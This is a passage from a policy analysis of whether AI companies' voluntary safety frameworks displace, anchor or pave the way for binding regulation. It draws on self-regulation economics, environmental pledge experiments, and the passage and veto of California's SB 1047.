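In Lyon and Maxwell's model, companies do not always volunteer more as the threat of a law grows. Suppose the campaign costs only 10 and has a 45 percent chance of success. Companies would need measures worth about 78 to stop it. Because costs rise with the square of the effort, these measures would cost about 60 percent as much as obeying the law. Doing nothing is cheaper, since it carries only a 45 percent chance of having to obey. If that chance rises to 95 percent, voluntary measures become the better choice again.

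Companies also have to guess how much a campaign would cost their opponents. Lyon and Maxwell found that this uncertainty can lead companies to do more than they otherwise would, in case their opponents turn out to be well organized. They offered this as an explanation for why some companies regulate themselves when no law seems close, such as the American firms that cut greenhouse gas emissions while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. We can therefore infer little about a company's motives from the lack of an imminent bill. Anthropic published its RSP before anyone had introduced SB 1047, but it could still have wanted to head off a law it thought might come.

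### Whether the public gains

In the example, the public is better off getting measures worth 75 without a campaign than winning a campaign, which would bring 100 at a cost of 30, or 70 net. The companies also gain, because they do less than the law would have required and spend nothing on lobbying. Economists call a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the published version of their paper, Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation always has this result, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

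Both sides can be content with a voluntary arrangement that still gives the public less protection than the law would have. Maxwell and colleagues found that a lobbying contest already produces weaker pollution rules than would be best for society, and that self-regulation may move the outcome even further from that ideal.

The welfare result depends on consumers being able to campaign as effectively after firms self-regulate as before. In Maxwell and colleagues' main case, voluntary control leads the government to require less, but the reduction is smaller than what the firms volunteered. Consumers who campaign therefore end up with more control in total than if the firms had done nothing. If they choose not to campaign even though they could get this better result, they must be better off too. But if self-regulation weakened their threat to campaign, it could leave them worse off. Some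 critics of RSPs feared this when they warned against using up political attention on a weak measure.

Maxwell and colleagues also assume that firms cannot reverse their voluntary measures. For example, a factory might build cleaner methods into its equipment, or a logging company might sell an environmental group the legal right to dictate how it cuts trees. An AI company can revise its framework, and developers have since dropped some of their commitments. An if-then commitment is closer to a factory's promise to install a filter if its smoke becomes dangerous, made while reserving the right to change its mind.

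Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, added that the benefits of self-regulation might be smaller than those of government regulation, and that they depend on firms making a genuine effort. The model is also limited because it includes only the firms and the consumers who could campaign. An AI catastrophe could harm people in other countries and future generations, who have no say in whether a campaign in California or the United States is worthwhile.

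Maxwell and colleagues supported their theory with data on 17 toxic chemicals that the US government did not regulate. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. States with more members of conservation groups per person tended to have lower emissions. The researchers took higher membership as a sign that regulation was more likely. Their statistical method was meant to account for the possibility that pollution itself led people to join these groups.

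In 1987 the federal government began requiring public disclosure of toxic releases. Maxwell and colleagues cautiously suggested that this information made regulation a more serious threat, even in most states where campaigns had been hard to organize. A disclosure requirement for AI developers might have a similar effect by giving campaigners more information and companies more reason to improve.

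The chemical data show that firms do more when they fear a law, but not that their efforts prevented one. They also give another reason not to judge AI commitments by the laws that followed. If the threat of a law leads firms to make promises, promises and laws could appear together even if every promise made a law less likely. The fact that California has both the leading developers and SB 53 is therefore weak evidence for the stepping-stone claim.

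### Why a regulator might wait

In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, the public decides once whether to campaign. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modeled companies, activists and a regulator who can act at any time. They concluded that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

The delay arises because the regulator and the company are in a war of attrition, in which each side waits, hoping the other will act first. A regulator has to pay to write and enforce a rule, so it would rather the company fixed the problem itself. The company would rather carry on as before, but it prefers its own rule to the government's. The problem continues while they wait. If self-regulation were impossible, the regulator would have no reason to wait.

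In Egorov and Harstad's model, self-regulation can substitute for law because a well-informed regulator can delay to avoid the cost of acting. The critics feared instead that politicians would believe weak promises. In the model, even a company that has promised nothing can benefit, as long as the regulator thinks it might. Karnofsky's advice to encourage voluntary commitments first would also have a government wait, but to learn what to require rather than to avoid the cost of acting.

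Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much harm occurs during it. The administrative savings from a voluntary rule may outweigh the harm from a year's delay when the pollution is slow and reversible. But if dangerous AI models arrive as soon as Campos feared, a year could matter far more than the cost of running an agency.

Activists also behave differently when there is a regulator. In an early version of their paper, released through the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, Egorov and Harstad explain that without a regulator, activists boycott a firm to make it regulate itself. With a regulator, the firm regulates itself to forestall a law, while activists start and continue boycotts to make a law more likely. In the 2015 version, they likewise find that a boycott raises the chance of self-regulation when there is no regulator and the chance of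 public regulation when there is one.

Egorov and Harstad note that their predictions fit the pattern of more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe. AI has followed a similar pattern so far, with the European Union adopting a general AI law while the US federal government relied largely on pledges. But the two places differ in many other ways, so the comparison only loosely supports the predictions.

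### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The models assume that people weigh what a law would add against what it takes to get it passed. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials respond to voluntary environmental programs.

The researchers used six issues, each with a strict proposed law. One law, for example, would ban all sales of bluefin tuna in the United States. Participants read an argument for the ban and one against it, then gave their opinion. Next they imagined that tuna companies had voluntarily agreed not to fish in part of the waters where bluefin live, and gave their opinion of the ban again. The researchers varied whether the agreement covered 40 or 20 percent of those waters and whether all or only half of the companies took part. Each participant then answered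 once more after the researchers changed the number of companies taking part.

The other issues were car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides that may harm bees, plastic packaging, and wind turbines that kill birds. Some of the programs were very modest. In the weaker version of the car program, every new car would get at least 40 miles per gallon by 2020. Existing rules already required an average of 38 to 39, and the proposed law would have required 60.

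The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition about climate change. The researchers also surveyed 1,708 American adults and two samples of government officials. They measured support for each law on a scale from 0 to 100.

The study's *Supporting Information* (2018) shows how much support changed among the activists and the first sample of officials. Each person answered questions about three issues, and the ranges below cover the averages for the first, second and third issues they saw.

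| Group | All companies, strong program | All companies, weak program | Half the companies, strong program | Half the companies, weak program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials, 2015 (923 people) | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

A weak program that covered the whole industry reduced support for a law far more than a strong program that covered half of it. Activists cared about the strength of the program, but less than about the number of companies it covered. The public responded to the number of companies in the same way, but did not distinguish between strong and weak programs. Follow-up experiments on insecticides and tuna in March 2018, with about 2,000 people each, produced the same results.

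This supports the fear that a weak pledge can satisfy people almost as well as a strong one. An industry that wants to forestall a law at the lowest cost would do best to agree on a modest pledge that every company will accept.

In the second sample, 608 officials considered programs that covered 50, 55, 75, 95 or 100 percent of the industry. The programs reduced support for a law much less when even a few companies refused to join. Support fell by 13 or 14 points, depending on question order, when every company took part, by 8 points at 95 percent, by 4 to 6 at 75 percent, and by 1 to 4 when about half took part.

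This result partly supports Hubinger's argument that governments regulate readily when only a reckless minority of companies holds out. Officials wanted a law more when some companies held out than when none did, but no more than when they had heard of no program. At 75 or 95 percent participation, they wanted it somewhat less than officials who had heard of no program. On this evidence, holdouts limit how much pledges reduce support for a law, but pledges still do not increase that support.

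In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that they observed the effect "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined". In the published article, they wrote more cautiously that it was strongest when all companies joined. The cautious wording fits the data better, because the apparent lack of effect from partial programs depends on how the researchers asked about them.

Audubon affiliates' support for a law fell by 3 to 6 points when they considered a program with half the companies first, but was about the same as with no program when they considered it after a program with all the companies. Having just imagined that every company had joined, they may have found half the industry disappointing. People who hear about a real pledge have usually not just imagined a universal one, so the fall of 3 to 6 points is probably the better guide. Similarly, in the first sample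 of officials, half-industry programs reduced support by about 4 points and whole-industry programs by about 9 on the first issue and first program they saw, though these figures come from fewer answers and are less precise.

Another concern is that people who are asked for their opinion twice might change it because they think they are supposed to. The 2018 experiments tested this by skipping the first question for some participants, and the results were much the same.

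The samples of officials have a more serious weakness. Only about 9 percent of invited officials completed the 2015 survey, and about 6 percent completed the 2016 survey. Roughly three quarters of the first sample and four fifths of the second worked in local government. The first sample included about 100 federal officials, and the second fewer than 40. The results show that people in public office can respond to pledges much as activists do, but they are weak evidence of how the few legislators who decide whether an AI bill passes would respond.

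### Experiments with different results

Dana and Nadler ran two studies and found that corporate action could also raise support for legislation. One possible reason is that people learn more from a company's action than how much of a problem remains. They may conclude from the company's spending that the problem is serious and, if it succeeds without going bankrupt, that its rivals could do the same and a law would not be too expensive.

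The questions in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues gave participants little opportunity to draw these conclusions from the voluntary programs. Participants had already read why some people thought the problem was serious, and the programs stopped well short of the proposed laws, so they did not show that companies could afford to comply. For instance, a program to recycle plastic packaging is not evidence that food companies could manage without it. An experiment in which a company already does what the law would require should be more likely to find that the company's action helps the case for the law.

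An AI company that reports it has tested its models for dangerous capabilities and kept making money shows lawmakers that they could require such tests, but not that they could require a pause. A voluntary pledge to run such tests could therefore help a modest bill and hurt a strict one, as the anchoring claim predicts.

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested how accusing companies of exaggerating their environmental efforts affects public demand for regulation. He surveyed 2,112 Swiss citizens in late 2019. Some read about plastic waste from shops and others about greenhouse gases from imported cars. Within each topic, a comparison group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second group read that companies were pioneers in environmental protection and promised substantial results soon. A third read the same claims, followed by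 a mock magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing, the environmental equivalent of safety-washing.

Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered people's rating of how well the voluntary measures worked by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. It also made them more likely to say that protecting the environment was not in the companies' economic interest.

Across the two topics combined, the accusation did not significantly change support for strict regulation or compulsory public reports compared with the neutral text. Support for compulsory reports was 0.16 points higher among people who read the accusation than among those who read only the companies' claims, but this difference was only weakly significant.

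In the worked example, the campaign returns as soon as the public expects half the value of the measures to be lost. Kolcava's results suggest real opinion is slower to react. People can stop trusting a company's promises without deciding they want a new law. Those who read that shops were greenwashing, for example, became more likely to hold consumers responsible for plastic waste. Many also already supported strict rules on disposable products, which left less room for support to rise.

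The companies' claims also had little effect on policy views when nobody challenged them. The largest change, a 0.22-point fall in support for making shops report on their plastic use, was too small to distinguish from chance. It would be about 4 points on the 100-point scale that Malhotra and colleagues used, compared with the 20-point fall they found among Audubon affiliates.

Several differences in design could explain this gap. Malhotra and colleagues asked people to suppose that every company took a specific step, which removed doubt about whether companies would do as they said. Kolcava used real claims by Swiss industries and did not say what share of companies took part. His participants had probably heard such claims before, so even those who read the neutral text may have already taken them into account. Malhotra and colleagues also asked the same people about the law before and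 after describing the program, while Kolcava compared different groups. The 2018 follow-up suggests this difference mattered little.

Responses in Kolcava's survey also varied with people's politics. People on the left and those most concerned about the environment became less supportive of government action after reading the companies' claims, and the accusation did not raise their support above that of people who read the neutral text. People on the right and those less concerned about the environment tended to become more supportive of regulation after reading the accusation. Kolcava could not assign people's politics at random, so these comparisons are less reliable than his main results. They suggest that pledges may weaken support for regulation among a campaign's natural supporters, while exposing bad pledges may win over people outside it.

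Kolcava concluded that short-run changes in public opinion were unlikely to restrain companies, and that organized petitions and campaigns mattered more. If he is right, a scandal over an AI company's broken promise would lead to a law mainly where campaigners and legislators were ready to push for one.

### How far the results apply to AI

No survey experiment seems to have tested whether AI companies' safety pledges change support for AI laws. Any estimate must therefore rely on the environmental experiments, and AI differs from environmental policy in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

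The most important difference is how many companies took part. Pledges lowered support for a law most when all or nearly all companies joined, but only twelve companies had published AI safety frameworks by December 2025. That is closer to the programs that covered part of an industry, which lowered support by only a few points. The frameworks therefore probably did little to reduce demand for AI law among people who knew how many developers had none.

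But many people would not know this. Governments and newspapers often described the signers as the leading AI companies, and a politician who hears that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made commitments may think of them as the whole industry. That would be roughly right for rules that apply only to the most capable models. How much a pledge reduces demand for law may therefore depend on whether people compare the signers with all AI developers or only with the largest ones.

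If-then commitments are also harder to value than a tuna company's promise to stop fishing in certain waters. The tuna company's promise takes effect at once, and outsiders can check where its boats go. An AI company promises to act if a capability appears, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has. People who think the capability is far off may place little value on either the promise or a law, and have little reason to campaign. Those who think it is close have good reason to doubt that the company would pause when a pause was expensive. AI pledges are therefore less likely to satisfy the people who campaign hardest for a law.

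Ordinary voters probably know even less about AI frameworks than about recycling programs. Every participant in the experiments read about the companies' efforts just before answering, whereas most voters have never read an RSP. Any effect on AI law would more likely come through officials and their staff, who hear about the policies directly from companies. The experiments with officials left out lobbying. A company can bring up its framework each time a bill appears, so a single survey question might understate the effect.

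Finally, the experiments do not show whether pledges change the kind of law people want. Malhotra and colleagues asked about only one strict law per issue. Someone who stopped supporting a ban on tuna sales might still have supported a law making the companies keep their promise. Kolcava asked about compulsory reports, which resemble a disclosure duty, and found that the companies' claims did not significantly reduce support for them. But neither he nor Malhotra and colleagues asked about a duty to comply, such as the one in SB 53.

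A useful experiment on AI would tell one group of participants that every leading developer had adopted a framework, another that several had not, and a comparison group nothing about frameworks. Some participants would also learn that companies can revise their commitments. All participants would then say whether they supported a disclosure duty, a duty to comply and a prescribed safeguard. If frameworks reduced support only for the prescribed safeguard, that would favor the anchoring claim. Reduced support for all three would favor the substitution claim, and increased support for all three would favor the stepping-stone claim.

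## California's SB 1047 and the reasons it failed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Because one person's decision stopped the bill, the veto is a fairly direct test of the claim that companies' voluntary commitments substituted for binding regulation. If those commitments had made the law seem unnecessary, its opponents would have had good reason to cite them.

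The bill predates the first if-then commitment. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, dated its first detailed outline to September 2023. *Time* reported on the outline on 13 September, six days before Anthropic published its RSP. The RSP's publication therefore cannot have prompted the bill, though it may have influenced the later text. The White House pledges of July 2023 came before both.

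### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if this cost more than $10 million.

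The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human oversight and a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime. Harm did not count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

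SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and make sure staff followed it as written. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test whether the model could cause critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a full shutdown. It also had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it, which would have ruled out much of the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues later found in company frameworks.

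A full shutdown meant stopping training and turning off every copy of the model that the developer controlled. Before training began, the developer had to have the technical means to do this. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, an important limit for companies that publish their models' weights.

The bill also set its own standard by barring developers from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. To judge whether a developer had done so, a court could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models.

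This comparison would have given company frameworks legal weight. A developer with a much weaker protocol than its rivals would have been easier to sue, so an improvement at one company would have put pressure on the others. If every protocol was weak, each company could have cited the others in its defense. But the bill made the comparison "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

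The state attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation of any part of the bill. Fines for breaking the safety rules applied only if the violation caused harm, such as injury or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing power could have faced a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one.

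SB 1047 would have required developers to make disclosures and to comply with a broadly worded safeguard. The bill set the level of care and left developers to work out how to reach it. Most of the developers' duties had some counterpart in the frameworks that companies had already published, but the bill usually went further.

| Duty in the final bill | Closest company practice in mid-2024 | How the bill went further |
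|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety protocol | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks | The state could enforce the protocol |
| Test whether the model could cause critical harm | All three frameworks relied on tests for dangerous capabilities | Developers had to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them |
| Protect the model from theft and misuse | The frameworks called for stronger security as models became more dangerous | Protection suited to the risk had to be in place before training |
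| Withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to hold back models without adequate safeguards | A court could overrule the developer, and careless rivals were no excuse |
| Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 | Some frameworks stated an intention to commission outside audits | Audits were compulsory, and developers had to publish redacted reports |
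| Report to the attorney general | Companies decided what to tell governments | A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement, and incidents had to reach the state within 72 hours |
| Check the identity and plans of customers buying large amounts of computing power | The frameworks dealt with developers' own models | The duty fell on cloud companies |

The bill would also have protected employees who reported violations, started plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance.

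### What lawmakers removed

The spring version of the bill was stricter. In March, the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that developers would have to determine, before training a model, that it would not have a hazardous capability or come close to one (CalChamber, 2024). They would certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, and the bill's penalties included deleting the model. The Chamber called the requirement to certify before training a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model before training it.

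On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if lawmakers made a long list of changes. It wanted the state to require a safety protocol but let each developer decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would act mainly against developers that failed to publish or carry out a protocol, or that lied about it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

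Lawmakers amended the bill substantially in August. They dropped the Frontier Model Division, narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to its liability. The final text omits a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models that Anthropic had asked lawmakers to delete. Anthropic had also objected in July to requiring "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and the final text requires "reasonable care" instead.

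Anthropic did not get every change it wanted. It had asked for 15 days to report safety incidents, but the deadline stayed at 72 hours. The bill also kept its duties on cloud companies and its protections for contractors who report violations. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill now seemed about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's proposal.

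Some changes over the summer made the bill stricter. The final text started audits in 2026, rather than in 2028 as in an earlier set of amendments described by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The August amendments also added public reporting, which even some opponents welcomed.

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The companies' pledges did not stop the legislature from passing a bill that went well beyond them.

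### Who cited the companies' promises

Wiener used the developers' voluntary commitments as an argument for the bill. In August, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told him that the standards his bill relied on did not exist yet. Wiener answered that the largest developers had already made commitments to the White House and in Seoul that matched the bill's requirements. He said the bill's main purpose was to make them perform the safety tests they had "repeatedly committed to perform", and that the public should not have to rely on unenforceable promises.

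He repeated the argument in a press release, preserved by the Longterm Wiki, when OpenAI opposed the bill. He made it again when the bill passed, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The campaign group Accountable Tech also urged Newsom to sign, saying the country could not keep betting its safety on voluntary commitments.

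Supporters described SB 1047 as only enforcing what companies had already promised, partly as a tactic to make it sound modest to moderate lawmakers. The White House pledges contained nothing like the bill's audits, fines or ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. But supporters could not have described the bill this way if the companies had promised nothing.

In July, Anthropic wrote that it had applied its RSP to two major product launches and found the policy effective and a reasonable burden for a company that could afford to train a covered model. It concluded that the state could require other developers to have something similar. But the first launch had exposed many ambiguities in the policy, even though the company's leaders had spent months drafting it. Anthropic took this as a reason not to let the state decide what a good protocol contained.

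The letter therefore supports both the stepping-stone claim and the anchoring claim. Experience with a voluntary framework made a leading developer willing to accept a law, and the developer used that experience to argue for keeping the law close to what it was already doing.

By August, Anthropic was also describing the limits of voluntary frameworks. It said that some companies had not adopted one, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its tests. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but was not certain. It suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years.

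OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on 21 August and cited the White House pledges as part of the federal government's progress on AI safety. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the pledges had reinforced OpenAI's existing practices and helped to standardize safety work across the industry. He did not mention the Seoul commitments, which OpenAI's rivals and Wiener had cited, or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, although Wiener's bill would have required a document much like it.

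Kwon wanted Congress to regulate the most capable models, because he thought their dangers concerned national security and a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. He did not argue that the pledges made regulation unnecessary. But the three federal bills he said OpenAI supported were milder than SB 1047. As he described them, one backed the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research computing, and the third supported AI education.

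The trade groups came closest to saying that voluntary measures were enough. In *Vote "No" on SB 1047* (2024), a notice to Assembly members, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies said many of their members had signed the White House commitments because they favored a national approach. In the Chamber's *Request for Veto* (2024), the coalition told Newsom that the federal government was already acting and again mentioned members' support for the commitments. It then said it would support "something similar" in California through an executive order or a bill the following year.

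A lawmaker could take this as an offer to replace a strict bill with something closer to the pledges. The coalition still accepted that a law might follow, so the offer fits the anchoring claim at least as well as the substitution claim. CalChamber had already compared the bill with the pledges in March, complaining that the bill went further than any voluntary commitments, federal guidance or foreign law to date.

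Two other trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, offered cooperation with the federal government as an alternative. Their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) described leading companies' work with the AI Safety Institute as a "sensible way" to make models safer while methods of measuring risk were still at an early stage. This is in effect a substitution argument, since the institute could not compel anyone to follow its guidance, but it is more about testing with a government body than about companies' own promises.

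Several other opponents argued against the bill without mentioning company pledges. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called it premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. Lofgren's letter of 7 August dealt with immature science, open-source models and the danger of driving companies away (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, a fellow California Democrat in the House, told the speaker of the Assembly that they still opposed the amended bill, though they praised its public reporting and whistleblower protections (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

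Press accounts of the Google and Meta letters describe similar objections. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a Meta executive who accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Meta had signed the Seoul commitments a few weeks earlier, promising to set its own risk thresholds. Its promise to develop standards was consistent with opposing a legal duty to meet them immediately, but Wiener had some reason to ask why the companies could make the promise and not accept the duty. Nidumolu reported for Reuters that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavorable for AI development, and that Google had also written to Wiener with concerns.

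The governor did not cite the pledges as an argument for or against the bill. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Critics of RSPs had already said that voluntary promises, which the bill was meant to enforce, created a false sense of security.

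| Actor | Position | Commitments cited | Use made of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Author of the bill | White House and Seoul | To show that the duties were reasonable and needed enforcement |
| Anthropic, July | Support if amended | Company frameworks and Seoul | To support a compulsory protocol but oppose detailed state rules |
| Anthropic, August | Benefits likely outweigh costs | Company frameworks | To show what a law could add |
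| OpenAI | Opposed | White House | To show federal progress |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | White House, and voluntary commitments generally | To show support for a national approach, and that the bill went too far |
| SIIA and CTA | Opposed | None by name | Offered work with the AI Safety Institute as the better route |
| Google and Meta | Opposed | Press accounts describe other objections | |
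| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | None | |
| Lofgren and Eshoo | Opposed | None | |
| Newsom | Vetoed the bill | None | |

On the public record, if-then commitments helped the case for SB 1047 more than the case against it. Wiener and Anthropic both cited the Seoul commitments or companies' frameworks to show that at least the core of the bill was workable. The opponents who named specific pledges cited the White House ones, which were not if-then commitments.

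### Whether the Carnegie paper mattered

Karnofsky published his Carnegie Endowment primer on 13 September 2024, while the bill was on Newsom's desk and 16 days before he vetoed it. Newsom could have cited, as expert support for a veto, its remark that it was "likely too early to prescribe adherence to specific if-then commitments". The remark would have carried extra weight because Karnofsky favored regulation in the long run.

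The public record shows no sign that Newsom used the Carnegie Endowment primer. Its main text does not name SB 1047, and Newsom does not mention the primer or if-then commitments. He refers instead to forthcoming guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and to ongoing risk studies by his own agencies.

The primer's advice also did not clearly count against the bill. SB 1047 let each developer choose its own tripwires and tests, so it did not prescribe specific if-then commitments. Karnofsky recommended incentives for companies to write such commitments, and a supporter could have described the bill's protocol in those terms. An opponent could have replied that audits and lawsuits over the general duty of reasonable care would have led auditors and courts to prescribe the details.

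Months earlier, California lawmakers had heard the broader argument that the science was too immature. In March, CalChamber asked them to let the AI Safety Institute finish its work first. Anthropic, Lofgren and the trade groups made versions of the argument in July and August. In mid-September, Newsom warned at the Dreamforce technology conference that the bill could have a "chilling effect" on the industry, CBS News reported. He spoke four days after the primer came out, which left little time for it to change his mind.

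The wording of the veto message suggests that Newsom or his staff drew on the earlier letters. Lofgren had said she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same eight words to describe the institute's work. She called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy", and he said the same of the technology. His point about smaller models also matches a complaint in the Chamber's veto request. Politicians share stock phrases, so these matches don't prove that one text came from another, but nothing in the message matches Karnofsky's warning as closely.

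Anthropic had told the governor that strategies for reducing risk were "in a state of rapid evolution", and he used similar language when he wrote that they were "rapidly evolving". The voluntary frameworks could have contributed to the veto because Anthropic, the company with the most experience of running one, reported that methods were still changing. A governor who wanted a reason to wait could use that report while ignoring Anthropic's conclusion that the bill was probably worth having.

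### Other explanations for the veto

Many opponents wanted federal rules instead. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that states should defer to Congress on this subject, though they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal override. After the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were both making progress (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

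This explains the opposition in Congress better than the veto. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in addressing national security risks. He therefore does not seem to have vetoed the bill to leave the matter to the federal government. Anthropic had also warned him that Congress would probably not act in time.

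Supporters of the bill responded to the argument that Congress should regulate AI by asking Congress to act. MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the members of Congress who had sought the veto and asked them to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had praised, such as its whistleblower protections.

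Some groups with little interest in protecting the largest companies opposed the bill because they worried about its effect on open-source AI. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's aims but feared it would harm people who build on freely available models. Lofgren argued that developers would stop releasing such models if they could be liable for what others did with them. Wiener had limited the shutdown duty to models in the developer's possession, but he could not resolve the concern about liability without giving up liability for modified copies. Newsom does not mention open source in his veto message, so the issue probably mattered most because it widened the coalition against the bill.

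Fear of losing companies appears more directly in Newsom's veto message. He opened by saying that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. OpenAI and Lofgren had both said companies might leave. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, so moving a headquarters would achieve little. This was legally sound, but a governor might still worry about where founders would start their next company.

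Newsom's stated objection to thresholds based on size is the hardest to take at face value. SB 1047 used size to decide which developers had to run tests, and the tests then helped decide what safeguards a model needed, which is close to how if-then commitments work. If Newsom's main worry was that small models might be dangerous too, he could have signed the bill and asked for another to cover them. The blogger TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that Newsom found the bill too narrow, and pointed to the heavy lobbying the governor had received.

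The lobbying against the bill was both heavy and broad. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress among the bill's opponents. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who has her own startup, also spoke against it, and Fortune (2024) reports that Newsom then chose her to help lead an expert group on future rules. More than a few AI company employees supported the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes staff who called it "feasible and appropriate" for their companies to test powerful models and put reasonable safeguards in place.

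Lobbying is compatible with the other explanations because it is a way of delivering arguments. Most plausibly, worry about California's AI industry made Newsom reluctant to sign, opposition within his own party made a veto safer, and the bill's size thresholds gave him a reason he could defend in public. This explanation does not depend on the companies' pledges.

### Influence in private

Silence about the pledges is only weak evidence that they played no part in the bill's failure. A company that publicly told a governor its promises made a law unnecessary would invite Wiener's reply, which was to ask why it objected to a law requiring what it already intended to do. The company could make the argument more safely in a private meeting, describing its tests in detail and presenting the bill as a clumsy version of its own work. A governor persuaded by that argument would have good reason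 to leave it out of a message to voters.

Lobbyists met officials repeatedly over several months, and the pledges may also have affected how urgent the problem seemed. Malhotra and colleagues found that officials supported a strict law less after hearing that a whole industry had taken voluntary action. The pledges could have influenced Newsom in this way without his thinking of them as a reason, in which case neither his veto message nor an honest interview would reveal it.

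Another decision that month counts against a strong form of the substitution claim. In the White House pledges, companies had promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks. Newsom still signed SB 942, a bill on the same subject, ten days before the veto. That law was cheaper to comply with than SB 1047 and drew far less opposition.

A single veto cannot show what would have happened without the pledges. Wiener would have lacked one of his best arguments and the trade groups would have lacked a supporting point, but Newsom could still have raised his stated objections. This assessment could change if the governor's correspondence, or testimony from staff who attended meetings with the companies, showed that anyone had offered a safety framework as a reason to reject the bill.

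## What later laws took from company frameworks

Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The European Commission had published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that July, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December. All three center on a safety framework that the developer writes. They differ mainly in whether anyone else can decide that the framework is too weak.

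### The route to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group to advise on rules for the most capable models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had spoken against SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie had published Karnofsky's primer on if-then commitments, so the group could easily have known about the idea, but this doesn't show that the idea influenced its advice.

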